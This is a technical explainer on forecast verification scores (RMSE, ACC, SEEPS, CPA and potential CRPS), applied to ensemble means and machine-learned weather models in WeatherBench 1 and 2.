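Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass over place A or place B. It will lower Z500 by 200 m where it passes and leave the other place at climatology. In a large ensemble, about half the members put the storm at A and half at B, so the ensemble mean is 100 m below climatology at both.

A single member is exactly right half the time and otherwise 200 m wrong at both places, while the ensemble mean is always 100 m wrong at both. Over many such cases, the member has an RMSE of 141 m and an ACC of 0.50, and the mean has an RMSE of 100 m and an ACC of 0.71. The mean is better on both scores, even though it always forecasts a pair of half-strength storms, which never occurs.

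### Averaging in an ideal ensemble

The same result holds in any ideal ensemble, where the truth and every member consist of a common predictable signal plus independent noise. Let $A_a$ be the unit, and let the signal have variance R and the noise variance 1 − R:

$$a = s + e_0, \qquad f_m = s + e_m .$$

A member has only the signal in common with the truth, so its ACC is R. Its error is the difference between two independent noise terms, so its squared RMSE is 2(1 − R). Averaging M members keeps the signal and divides the noise variance by M:

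$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{R + (1-R)/M}}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE}^2 = (1-R)\left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right).$$

| Members averaged | ACC, R = 0.5 | RMSE / $A_a$, R = 0.5 | ACC, R = 0.9 | RMSE / $A_a$, R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

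In a large ensemble, the ACC of the ensemble mean approaches √R, and its RMSE is lower than a member's by a factor of √2, regardless of R. With 50 members, ENS comes close to both limits. The slides *Climate model ensembles in high dimensions* (2020) explain the factor geometrically. The truth and a member lie equally far from the mean in unrelated directions, so the three form a right triangle, and the side from the member to the truth is √2 times as long as each of the other two.

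No other forecast from the same information can do better on either score. If the forecast is x, the expected squared error is

$$E[(a-x)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + (x - E[a])^2,$$

where the variance and the expected value E[a] are those of the truth given everything known at the start. The error is smallest when x equals this conditional mean, which is what a large ideal ensemble's mean estimates. The limit on ACC has a different cause. A forecast cannot correlate with the truth's noise, so even a perfect match to the signal gives an ACC of only √R. This is why squared-error training blurs multi-day forecasts, as Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*.

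In an ideal large ensemble, the standard deviation of the members around their mean, called the spread, equals the RMSE of the mean. Rasp and colleagues found that, except for precipitation, the ratio of the two was near 1 for ENS, especially at longer lead times. They caution that the global ratio can hide differences between the tropics and other regions.

The square-root rule for ACC is less certain to hold. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in large-ensemble subseasonal forecasts* (Roberts and Vitart, 2024) discusses systems whose mean correlates better with the truth than with its own members. If this happens because the members' signal is too weak, averaging raises the ACC by more than the rule predicts. If the members share errors, averaging cannot remove them, and the gain is smaller.

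Some of the ensemble mean's gain in RMSE comes from averaging alone, however good or bad the ensemble is. At every grid point, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of the members around the mean. The mean's RMSE is therefore lower than the members' pooled RMSE unless the members are all identical. *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error* makes a similar point about climate models, where the mean often beats almost every member. A mean beating its own members is not, by itself, evidence that the underlying model is good.

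### The results for 2020

In WeatherBench 2, the ensemble mean had a lower RMSE than HRES from about two days ahead for pressure and temperature, and from about 12 hours ahead for wind and humidity. The mean of an ideal ensemble would have an advantage from the start, but HRES was not a member of the ensemble. It had a finer grid in 2020 (0.1° against 0.2°) and started from the unperturbed analysis. While errors are small, the perturbations largely cancel in the average, so the mean stays close to an unperturbed forecast. Averaging helps once the members differ in individual weather features, which happens sooner for wind and humidity because they vary more over short distances.

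The deterministic machine-learned models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi and NeuralGCM, a hybrid with a physics-based core) had lower errors than the ensemble mean for the first three to six days. After that, the ensemble mean had the lowest error. Rasp and colleagues link this to training, because most of these models were trained to forecast one to three days ahead and smooth by about the amount that suits that range. The ensemble mean gets smoother as uncertainty grows. Differences in smoothing therefore explain part of its later lead over these models, as they did part of GraphCast's lead over HRES in the blurring test.

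### Missing detail and weakened storms

A power spectrum shows how much of a map's variation occurs at each wavelength. Rasp and colleagues computed spectra along circles of latitude between 30° and 60° in both hemispheres. HRES had nearly the same spectrum at every lead time, but the ensemble mean lost power, first at short wavelengths and later at longer ones.

An ideal ensemble would show this pattern. At each wavelength, the ensemble mean keeps a share of the variance equal to a single member's correlation with the truth at that wavelength. Large waves with a correlation of 0.9 keep 90% of their variance, and small waves with a correlation of 0.1 keep 10%.

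Most of the machine-learned models lost small-scale power between lead times of six hours and three days, and changed little afterwards. In Z500, however, they tended to have more small-scale power, especially at long lead times. Z500 is the usual headline field, so checking it alone would miss the smoothing in other fields. Google Research's *Spectra* page recommends looking at humidity at 700 hPa, about 3 km up, to see the effect. A realistic spectrum doesn't prove that a forecast is good, because a weather map from the previous week also has one.

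Averaging also distorts quantities that depend on several variables. If a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to come from the south-west or the north-west, the average is a west wind of only 14 m/s. GraphCast's wind speeds had a low bias that grew with lead time, but its west–east and south–north wind components did not.

Hurricane Laura, the most damaging Atlantic hurricane of 2020, is an example of this. In forecasts from 23 August, HRES predicted the track and landfall well. The ensemble mean got both the strength and the location wrong because it averaged several possible tracks. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predicted reasonable tracks but too weak a storm. Kochkov and colleagues found that, in forecasts started half a day earlier, the individual members of ENS and of NeuralGCM's ensemble stayed sharp even at long lead times, so only the averaging had removed the detail.

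The ensemble mean can also forecast a storm well if most members agree. Its forecast of storm Alex from 29 September 2020 predicted reasonably well the isolated trough that lay over the English Channel five days later, whereas the machine-learned models predicted a continuous trough from Iceland to England. Two storms are too few to estimate how often either outcome occurs.

### Newer models

A machine-learned model can resemble an ensemble mean without averaging any forecasts. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten-day forecasts for 2024 from weather centres around the world. The China Meteorological Administration's machine-learned model had the lowest RMSE for 500 hPa temperature beyond day 7. But by day 10 its winds near the jet stream had lost energy at all wavelengths below about 8000 km, probably because its developers had trained it on forecasts up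 to ten days long. The other machine-learned models lost energy mainly below about 2000 km.

The German weather service trained its model only on three-hour steps. It kept more energy than the other machine-learned entries, but its errors grew faster. Hybrid models, which steer a physics-based model towards the large-scale pattern of a machine-learned forecast, recovered much of the missing detail, but their RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 K higher than that of the forecasts used to steer them. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues call competitive RMSE, bias and anomaly correlation "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for such models.

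Training on CRPS avoids much of this trade-off, because CRPS can evaluate the whole ensemble rather than one compromise map. For a single-valued forecast, CRPS is the mean absolute error. In an ideal large ensemble with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, CRPS is 1.13σ for one member, 0.80σ for the mean and 0.56σ for the full ensemble. Going from one member to the mean divides CRPS by √2, and going from the mean to the full ensemble does so again.

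*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, the model behind Google's WeatherNext 2, which was trained using CRPS. In 2023 forecasts, FGN's ensemble mean had a lower RMSE than that of GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind ensemble, for every variable, level and lead time, by 5.8% on average. FGN's individual forecasts still kept their small-scale power out to 15 days, which shows that an ensemble can have a very accurate mean without blurred members.

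*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor to WeatherNext 2 has a CRPS about 5% lower for upper-air variables in the medium range. Over six weeks in July and August 2026, its CRPS in the first forecast week was also about 10% lower than that of AIFS ENS v2, ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble. But training on CRPS at each point separately does not ensure that neighbouring values are consistent with each other. Individual WeatherNext 3 forecasts contain hexagonal patterns from the model's internal mesh, most visibly in precipitation, and station temperatures can jump every six hours. Medians and other quantiles are largely free of these artefacts.

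The WeatherBench 2 website now includes GenCast and FGN and offers forecast activity as a metric alongside RMSE and ACC. Google Research's *FAQ* warns that the ensemble mean "does not represent a realistic forecast".

### Rain and the three-category score

For precipitation, Rasp and colleagues use SEEPS, short for stable equitable error in probability space. The score sorts each day's rain into three categories. Below 0.25 mm a day counts as dry, and the boundary between light and heavy varies with place and season so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. Each combination of forecast and observed category has a penalty that depends on how often the place is dry. Where half of all days are dry, the penalties are:

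| | Observed dry | Observed light | Observed heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Forecast light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Forecast heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The average penalty is 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for forecasting the same category every day, whichever it is. The benchmark leaves out places that are dry on fewer than 10% or more than 85% of days.

HRES had the best SEEPS in 2020, and blurrier forecasts such as the ensemble mean did worse. Rasp and colleagues report that the order is reversed under RMSE, though they give no RMSE values. They scored all the rain forecasts against ERA5, whose rainfall can differ greatly from gauge measurements, so the ranking is uncertain.

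An invented example shows how such a reversal can arise. Half of all days are dry, a third bring 3 mm of rain and a sixth bring 24 mm, so the average is 5 mm. Each day the forecasters get a clue naming one of these three amounts. With 70% probability the clue is right, and otherwise the day's rain is a random draw from climatology. Each ensemble member is generated from the clue by the same rule, independently of the actual rain. The mean of a large ensemble is then 1.5 mm after a dry clue, 3.6 mm after a 3 mm clue and 18.3 mm after a 24 mm clue, so it never forecasts a dry day.

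| Forecast | RMSE | ACC | SEEPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single member | 8.7 mm | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Ensemble mean | 6.1 mm | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble mean, corrected to 0, 3 and 24 mm | 6.7 mm | 0.70 | 0.30 |

RMSE and ACC still agree here, but the single member scores better than the uncorrected mean on SEEPS because of the shape of the rain distribution. After a dry clue, the chance of no rain is 85%, yet the mean is 1.5 mm because heavy rain remains possible. The best forecast is therefore 1.5 mm for squared error, zero for absolute error, and "dry" for SEEPS. In a bell-shaped distribution, the mean is also the median and the most likely value, so the scores conflict much less.

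The last row of the table shows that the uncorrected mean's poor SEEPS did not come from a lack of information. The correction changes 1.5, 3.6 and 18.3 mm to 0, 3 and 24 mm, which keeps the forecasts in the same order and adds no information about the weather. The corrected mean still beats the single member on all three scores, although its RMSE is slightly higher than before the correction.

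## WeatherBench 1 scored by rank

The correction applied to the rain forecasts above changed their values but not their order, so a score that depends only on order would stay the same. Gneiting and Walz (2021), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, proposed such a score, the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA). They recommended it as a companion to RMSE in WeatherBench 1, the 2020 predecessor of WeatherBench 2, because RMSE and ACC had given very similar results there. The two measures do give similar results for smooth fields such as temperature. But for the temperature forecasts they examined, CPA probably adds little to a correlation calculated at each grid point, and some of its geographical pattern may come from the seasonal cycle.

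### How often RMSE and ACC disagreed

WeatherBench 1 is a benchmark for machine-learning forecasts of Z500 and the temperature at 850 hPa three and five days ahead. Forecasts for the test years, 2017 and 2018, are scored against ERA5 on a coarse 5.625° grid. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) uses RMSE as the primary score and puts ACC in an appendix. Gneiting and Walz cite it for the claim that the two scores behave alike, but Rasp, Dueben and colleagues make that claim only for smooth fields. They write that the choice of score matters "a lot more" for precipitation.

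*Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (Rasp and Thuerey, 2020) gives RMSE and ACC for 12 forecasts: six versions of the paper's neural network, three physics-based models, persistence and two kinds of climatology. Comparing every pair of forecasts on Z500, 850 hPa temperature and 2 m temperature at two lead times gives 396 comparisons. Leaving aside ties after rounding, RMSE and ACC rank the pair in opposite orders in only two of them.

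Both exceptions involve T42, a version of ECMWF's model with a grid spacing of about 310 km, and weekly climatology, the long-term average for each calendar week. For 850 hPa temperature on day 5, T42 has an RMSE of 3.83 K and an ACC of 0.78, while weekly climatology has 3.50 K and 0.77. The equation that links the scores explains the reversal. A constant climatology has an RMSE of 5.51 K, which is the activity of the analysis, so the amplitude ratio is about 1.08 for T42 and 0.77 for weekly climatology. Weekly climatology therefore has the amplitude that minimises its RMSE, whereas T42 is too active.

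There is another exception among the six forecasts that Gneiting and Walz went on to study. These are the scores from the 2020 benchmark for 850 hPa temperature three days ahead:

| Forecast | RMSE (K) | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| T63 (physics-based, about 210 km) | 1.85 | 0.94 |
| Neural network | 2.87 | 0.85 |
| T42 (physics-based, about 310 km) | 3.09 | 0.86 |
| Linear regression | 3.19 | 0.81 |
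| Persistence | 4.23 | 0.69 |

The neural network has a lower RMSE than T42 but also a slightly lower ACC. Its developers trained it on squared error, and its amplitude ratio of about 0.85 again equals its ACC. Rescaling T42's anomalies to their best amplitude would cut T42's RMSE to roughly 2.8 K, marginally below the network's. So even here ACC adds some information to RMSE, though the two models are nearly tied.

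RMSE and ACC rank precipitation forecasts differently. Of the ten forecasts of six-hour rainfall that Rasp and Thuerey scored on day 5, HRES had the highest ACC, 0.30, but also the second-highest RMSE, 2.59 mm. A constant climatology had an ACC of zero but a lower RMSE, 2.36 mm. The comparison is not quite fair, because damaged archive data limited the HRES rain scores to 2018, but one missing year is unlikely to explain such different ranks. Rasp and Thuerey consider both scores poorly suited to precipitation. By day 5 their own network's rain forecasts no longer contained extreme events, yet all six versions had an RMSE at least 0.2 mm lower than that of HRES.

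The agreement for temperature is also partly due to how the benchmark defines ACC. It subtracts a single average over all times of year at each grid point, so the anomalies keep their seasonal cycle. Even weekly climatology, which contains no information about the day's weather, gets an ACC of 0.77 for 850 hPa temperature and 0.85 for 2 m temperature. As an earlier example showed, a seasonal offset shared by forecast and analysis moves the ACC ranking towards the RMSE ranking. Subtracting a seasonal climatology instead might have made ACC more independent of RMSE without introducing a new score.

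### From one threshold to all thresholds

CPA extends a much older tool, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal processing and is now common in medicine and machine learning. Gneiting, Vogel and Walz (2019), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, note that ECMWF bases one of its supplementary headline scores, for strong wind, on the ROC curve, and that the WMO requires the curve for long-range temperature forecasts.

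An ROC curve needs an outcome that either happens or does not. Take five days of rain and two forecasts:

| Observed (mm) | Forecast A (mm) | Forecast B (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 30 |

The event here is at least 5 mm of rain, which occurred on three of the five days. If a user of forecast B issues a warning whenever the forecast is 5 mm or more, the user warns before two of the three events, a hit rate of 0.67, and on one of the two days without an event, a false alarm rate of 0.5. A higher warning level gives fewer false alarms and possibly fewer hits. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible warning level.

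The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen day with the event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen day without it, with ties counting as half. Forecast B has 0, 9 and 30 mm on the event days and 5 and 2 mm on the others. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.67. A useless forecast has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

Choosing 5 mm was arbitrary. Gneiting and Walz therefore calculate the AUC for every threshold that separates the observed values, and average the results:

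| Event | Pairs in the right order | AUC of forecast B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 mm | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| At least 5 mm | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| At least 9 mm | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| At least 30 mm | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.2 |

The weighted average is 0.80, and this is the CPA of forecast B. With $n$ different outcomes and $c$ of them below the threshold, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CPA} = \sum_{c=1}^{n-1} w_c\,\mathrm{AUC}_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{6\,c\,(n-c)}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

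Each threshold's weight is proportional to its number of pairs, so CPA is also the share of all these pairs that are in the right order, 16 out of 20. A pair of days counts once for every threshold between its two outcomes, so the days with 0 and 2 mm count once and the days with 0 and 30 mm count four times. CPA is therefore a weighted probability that the wetter of two days had the higher forecast, with each pair of days weighted by the number of ranks between its outcomes.

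If no two values are equal, there is a shortcut through Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the forecasts and the ranks of the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CPA} = \tfrac12\,(\rho_S + 1).$$

The outcomes in the example have ranks 1 to 5, and forecast B has ranks 3, 2, 1, 4 and 5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.6, which again gives a CPA of 0.80. Because sorting is fast, Gneiting and Walz could apply CPA to sets of 20 million forecasts without drawing any curves.

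A related measure, the C index, counts every pair of days equally. Forecast B has seven of the ten pairs in the right order, so its C index is 0.70. Its three mistakes all involve days with similar amounts of rain, so it scores higher on CPA. Gneiting and Walz prefer the weighted measure, CPA, because confusing two similar outcomes usually matters less than confusing very different ones. CPA also depends less on how finely the outcomes are recorded. For bell-shaped data, recording only whether the outcome is above or below the median changes the C index by up to about 10% and CPA by less than 2%.

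Rainfall records contain many dry days, so many outcomes are tied. CPA never compares two dry days with each other, and a perfect forecast still scores 1, which rank correlations don't guarantee when values are tied. The invented rain forecasts in the previous section have only three possible outcomes. The ensemble mean has a CPA of 0.85, both before and after its correction, and a single member has a CPA of 0.745. ACC ranked them in the same order, and the correction didn't change ACC either, because this correction was linear.

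The weights are largest in the middle of the distribution. For a large sample without ties, thresholds between the 25th and 75th percentiles carry 69% of the total weight, and thresholds above the 90th percentile carry less than 3%. CPA is thus a poor guide to how well a model separates heavy rain from very heavy rain. The AUC for the relevant threshold measures this directly.

### The same five days under three scores

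Forecast A puts all five days in the right order, so its CPA is 1. The other scores disagree:

| | RMSE (mm) | Correlation | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 9.4 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Forecast B | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Forecast A has a higher RMSE than B because it predicted 9 mm on the day that got 30 mm. This one error accounts for 441 of A's total squared error of 445. A's correlation is also lower because the relation between forecast and outcome bends sharply at the highest amounts. Even the best straight-line correction would leave A with an RMSE of 5.9 mm, well above B's.

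A relabelling can be nonlinear. Relabelling A's forecasts of 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9 mm as 0, 2, 5, 9 and 30 mm would make them perfect. No relabelling that preserves the order can do this for B, because its highest forecast among the three driest days was for the day without rain. The best such relabelling would replace B's three lowest forecasts with the average rainfall on those days, 2.3 mm, and lower its RMSE to 1.6 mm.

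Whether A is the better forecast depends on what the user can do with it. B is better for someone who uses the numbers as issued, because it predicted the wettest day exactly. Someone with a long record of A's forecasts could learn how much rain usually falls when A forecasts 9 mm. Five days are far too few for that, and the perfect relabelling above uses the outcomes it is supposed to predict. The next time A forecasts 9 mm, 12 mm might fall.

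Real forecasts show the same gap between order and calibration. Gneiting, Vogel and Walz compared forecasts of the probability of rain in the West Sahel during the 2014 monsoon. The raw ECMWF ensemble had an AUC of 0.77, and two statistically recalibrated versions had 0.75 and 0.76. Recalibration is meant to make rain fall about 70% of the time when the forecast probability is 70%, but AUC doesn't measure this. The slides therefore recommend showing AUC together with diagrams for checking the probabilities themselves. The same advice applies to CPA, which also measures potential predictive ability.

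### Six temperature forecasts by latitude

Gneiting and Walz applied CPA to the six forecasts of 850 hPa temperature listed earlier. They calculated RMSE, CPA and the C index at each grid point over 2017 and 2018, then averaged the results along each latitude band.

All six forecasts have low RMSE near the equator because temperatures there change little from day to day, and even persistence is not far behind HRES. HRES is best at every latitude and T63 comes second. Persistence is worst, and its error peaks near 50°N and 50°S, where travelling storms change temperatures rapidly. T42 has large errors at high southern latitudes and between 30° and 40°N. Gneiting and Walz attribute these to terrain missing from the coarse model, since the Antarctic plateau and the Himalayas lie at those latitudes.

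The CPA curves look quite different. In the tropics, where RMSE is lowest, CPA is also low for all the forecasts, which suggests that they predict little of the small variation there. CPA also falls sharply between 50°S and 60°S, a stormy belt that is almost entirely ocean, but has no equally deep drop at the same latitudes in the north. Gneiting and Walz suggest that data-driven methods have difficulty learning how the fast-moving lows in this belt behave. The C index shows much the same pattern as CPA.

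They conclude that RMSE and the rank-based measures reveal "orthogonal facets" of performance, and that WeatherBench should report both. The tropical result supports this, because a reader who saw only the RMSE curves could easily conclude that forecasts are best in the tropics.

### What CPA adds to a correlation

The contrast in the tropics arises because CPA does not depend on the size of the temperature variations. Neither does correlation, as Gneiting and Walz acknowledge. Suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 1 K at a tropical point and 6 K at a mid-latitude point, and the forecasts have RMSEs of 0.8 K and 2.4 K. If both forecasts are unbiased and have the amplitude that minimizes their RMSE, their correlations are 0.60 and 0.92. The tropical forecast has a third of the error but a much weaker correlation, so the contrast appears even without ranks.

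Their remaining objection to ACC is that it is based on averages of squares and products, like RMSE, and is therefore more closely aligned with it than a rank-based measure is. For bell-shaped data this makes no practical difference. If forecast and outcome are jointly Gaussian with correlation $r$, then

$$\mathrm{CPA} = \frac12 + \frac{3}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | CPA | $(1+r)/2$ | C index |
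|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 0.893 | 0.900 | 0.795 |

CPA rises whenever the correlation rises, so the two measures rank any two forecasts of the same outcomes in the same order. For positive correlations, CPA is within 0.01 of $(1+r)/2$, which is the correlation rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1. Because the relationship is nearly linear, averaging over grid points hardly changes it.

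The temperature data appear to be close to this ideal. Gneiting and Walz plotted CPA against the C index for individual grid points and for latitude bands, and the points fell very close to the curve for Gaussian data. Both measures use only ranks, so the temperatures themselves could still be somewhat skewed, which would affect the correlation. But temperature at 850 hPa has a much shorter tail than rainfall, so there is little reason to expect CPA and a local correlation to rank these six forecasts differently.

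A later study by the same group, *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025), allows a more direct comparison because it plots both ACC and CPA by latitude for the same six forecasts, with both scores calculated at each grid point. The group also counts ACC as a measure of potential predictive ability. In their discussion, they identify no latitude or forecast for which ACC and CPA lead to different conclusions. By the Gaussian formula, a fall of 0.1 in CPA corresponds to a fall of about 0.2 in correlation, so the tropics should stand out at least as clearly in the ACC curves as in the CPA curves.

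They also find that results under their newer measure, potential CRPS (PC), confirm the "unequivocal superiority" of the physics-based models. This is right for HRES and T63, but not for T42, which had a higher global RMSE than the neural network.

Gneiting and Walz did improve on the benchmark by calculating the score at each grid point. The benchmark's ACC pools all grid points before dividing, so a point with anomalies of 6 K contributes 36 times as much as one with anomalies of 1 K, and poor forecasts in the tropics barely affect the total. Scoring each point separately puts every place on its own scale. It also removes constant local biases, such as a model always being too warm over a plateau, which the pooled ACC counts as errors. A correlation over time at each grid point also has both advantages.

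A rank-based measure should help more where the relation between forecast and outcome is strongly curved. Yet even there the gain over correlation can be small. In one of their simulations, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues drew 10,000 values of a skewed weather quantity whose distribution depends on a known weather state. They then compared four forecasts, each an increasing function of that state:

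| Forecast | RMSE | ACC | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 0.641 | 0.878 |
| Mean outcome for that state | 7.58 | 0.648 | 0.878 |
| Median outcome | 7.75 | 0.648 | 0.878 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 0.647 | 0.878 |

All four forecasts contain the same information, and only CPA gives them identical scores. ACC comes close, with values that differ by just 0.007, while the largest RMSE is 64% above the smallest. When the same forecasts were scored against the square of the outcome, which has a longer tail, ACC fell to about 0.43 but still differed by only 0.006 across the four. CPA stayed at 0.878, which is an advantage for a user who doesn't want the score to depend on whether the outcome is expressed as, for example, wind speed or its square.

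The five-day example produced a much bigger disagreement because a single very wet day dominated the correlation. Rain is therefore the natural test for CPA in WeatherBench 1, but Gneiting and Walz analysed only temperature from that benchmark. They applied CPA to rain over Europe in a separate comparison of HRES with persistence. HRES was so clearly ahead at all lead times from one to five days that the choice of score could hardly have changed the result.

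### The seasonal cycle in the ranks

ACC is calculated from anomalies, but CPA can be calculated from raw values. Gneiting and Walz describe the input as 850 hPa temperature and don't mention subtracting a climatology, so they evidently ranked raw temperatures. Related work from the group, *Statistical methods for probabilistic forecasts of real-valued outcomes* (Walz, 2024), also uses raw values. It plots seven years of forecasts from the same benchmark for a grid point over Poland, on a scale from 255 to 295 K. Much of that range is the difference between winter and summer. CPA on raw temperatures therefore gives forecasts credit for predicting the seasonal cycle, which anomalies were introduced to prevent.

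How much credit depends on the place. Suppose a forecast has full amplitude and its anomalies have a correlation of 0.6 with the real ones everywhere. Only the size of the seasonal cycle differs, and for simplicity it is treated as bell-shaped and unrelated to the weather anomalies:

| Seasonal cycle relative to weather anomalies | CPA of the forecast, raw temperature | CPA of climatology, raw temperature | CPA of the forecast, anomalies |
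|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as large | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Half as large | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| None | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The forecast is equally good in all three places, but CPA on raw temperatures varies from 0.79 to 0.93. Seasonal temperature differences could therefore explain part of the geographical pattern. The northern middle latitudes contain large continents with cold winters and hot summers. Between 50°S and 60°S, the ocean keeps summer and winter temperatures much closer, and near the equator they barely differ. These smaller seasonal differences would lower CPA in the same places where Gneiting and Walz found it to be low, even if the weather there were no harder to forecast.

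Their explanations may still be right. Mobile lows over the Southern Ocean may well be difficult for a simple neural network to predict, and the tropical deficit probably isn't only seasonal. When Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues later measured GraphCast's skill against a climatology that varies with the season, they still found less skill in the tropics than in the middle latitudes at short lead times, though they used other variables. But the size of the southern drop in particular is hard to interpret until someone repeats the calculation with anomalies.

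Scoring raw temperatures also shrinks the differences in CPA between models. Where the seasonal cycle is 1.5 times as large as the weather anomalies, a second forecast with an anomaly correlation of 0.5 would have a CPA of 0.917, which is 0.016 below the first. The gap is 0.05 when the same forecasts are scored on anomalies.

More seriously, raw temperatures bring back part of the advantage of smoothing. Multiplying all anomalies by 0.6 keeps them in the same order, so it doesn't change a CPA calculated from them. It does change the order of the raw temperatures, because a warm day in April and a cool day in June move closer to their monthly averages and may change places. In the first row of the table, this damping would raise the CPA from 0.933 to 0.944 without adding any information to the forecast. A neural network trained on squared error learns to damp its forecasts in a similar way,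 so CPA on raw temperatures can favour it over a physics-based model with realistic activity.

Pooling different places has the same effect as pooling seasons. In their comparison over Europe, Gneiting and Walz ranked all grid boxes and all days of a year together, in a region stretching from the Sahara to the Arctic. A temperature forecast then gets credit for predicting that Algeria will be warmer than Norway. Their finding that HRES improved steadily between 2007 and 2018 should still hold, since the same easy pairs were included every year and the CPA of persistence stayed roughly constant. The score's absolute level is much less informative. Gneiting and colleagues warn about such spurious skill for a related score and recommend a reference that varies with place and season. For CPA, the simplest remedy is to subtract a seasonal climatology at each grid point before ranking.

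## WeatherBench 2 rescored after recalibration

CPA has no physical unit, so a forecaster cannot tell from a CPA of 0.88 how many degrees of uncertainty remain. It also stays the same when the outcomes are stretched. In 2025 Gneiting and colleagues proposed the potential CRPS (PC). Like CPA, it does not depend on the scale of a model's output, but it has the unit of the outcome, such as kelvin or pascals. To compute it, they recalibrate each model's forecasts as well as possible without changing their order, then score the result. By this measure, GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather and HRES on 2020 data for sea-level pressure, 2 m temperature and 10 m wind speed at every lead time they tested. The evidence is good for pressure and wind, but the temperature result comes from a version of GraphCast whose fine-tuning data included 2020.

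### From a single value to a probability forecast

PC relies on CRPS, the standard score for probability forecasts. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2 \, dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 10 °C and 14 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 10 °C. The forecast probability is then wrong by 0.5 over a range of 4 K, so the CRPS is 0.25 × 4 = 1 K. A single-valued forecast of 12 °C would have scored 2 K, its absolute error.

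Isotonic distributional regression (IDR) turns single values into probability forecasts. It assigns a probability distribution to each forecast value under one constraint: when the forecast value goes up, no percentile of the distribution may go down. Among all the sets of distributions that meet this constraint, IDR finds the one with the lowest mean CRPS, and it has no settings to tune. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, give the solution explicitly. For forecasts sorted so that $x_1 < \dots < x_n$,

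$$\hat F_j(z) = \min_{k \le j}\; \max_{l \ge j}\; \frac{1}{l-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{l} \mathbb{1}\{y_i \le z\}.$$

In practice, IDR takes one threshold $z$ at a time and notes on which days the outcome stayed at or below it. The probability of this should fall as the forecast value rises. Where it rises instead, IDR averages neighbouring days until the order is right. Here are four invented days, with the fitted probability that the temperature is at most 8, 9 or 11 °C:

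| Forecast (°C) | Outcome (°C) | At most 8 | At most 9 | At most 11 | CRPS after recalibration (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 8 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 14 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The first day had a lower forecast than the second, but only the second was as cold as 8 °C, so IDR averages the two days and gives each a probability of 1/2 of 8 °C or below. For 9 °C, it has to average the first three days. A forecast of 10 °C then means a two-thirds chance of 9 °C and a one-third chance of 11 °C. The last forecast becomes 15 °C with certainty.

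PC is the mean of the last column, 0.46 K. The mean absolute error of the forecasts as issued is 1.75 K, mostly because of the first day. If the model had issued 20, 30, 31 and 90 for the same four days, its PC would still be 0.46 K.

The natural reference is a forecast that gives the same distribution every day, that of all the outcomes. Its mean CRPS is half the average absolute difference between two outcomes drawn at random, 1.44 K here. The PC skill score is 1 − 0.46/1.44 = 0.68. It always lies between 0 and 1, because the reference distribution is one of the fits IDR allows.

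IDR typically produces probabilities that are simple fractions, such as 1/2 and 2/3. On new data, the forecast probability of a value at or below the observed one should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but Biegert and colleagues found that it clusters at these simple fractions. For three-day wind forecasts from an AI model, smoothing the distributions largely removed the clusters but lowered the mean CRPS only from 0.4397 to 0.4395 m/s, so the clustering hardly affects the score.

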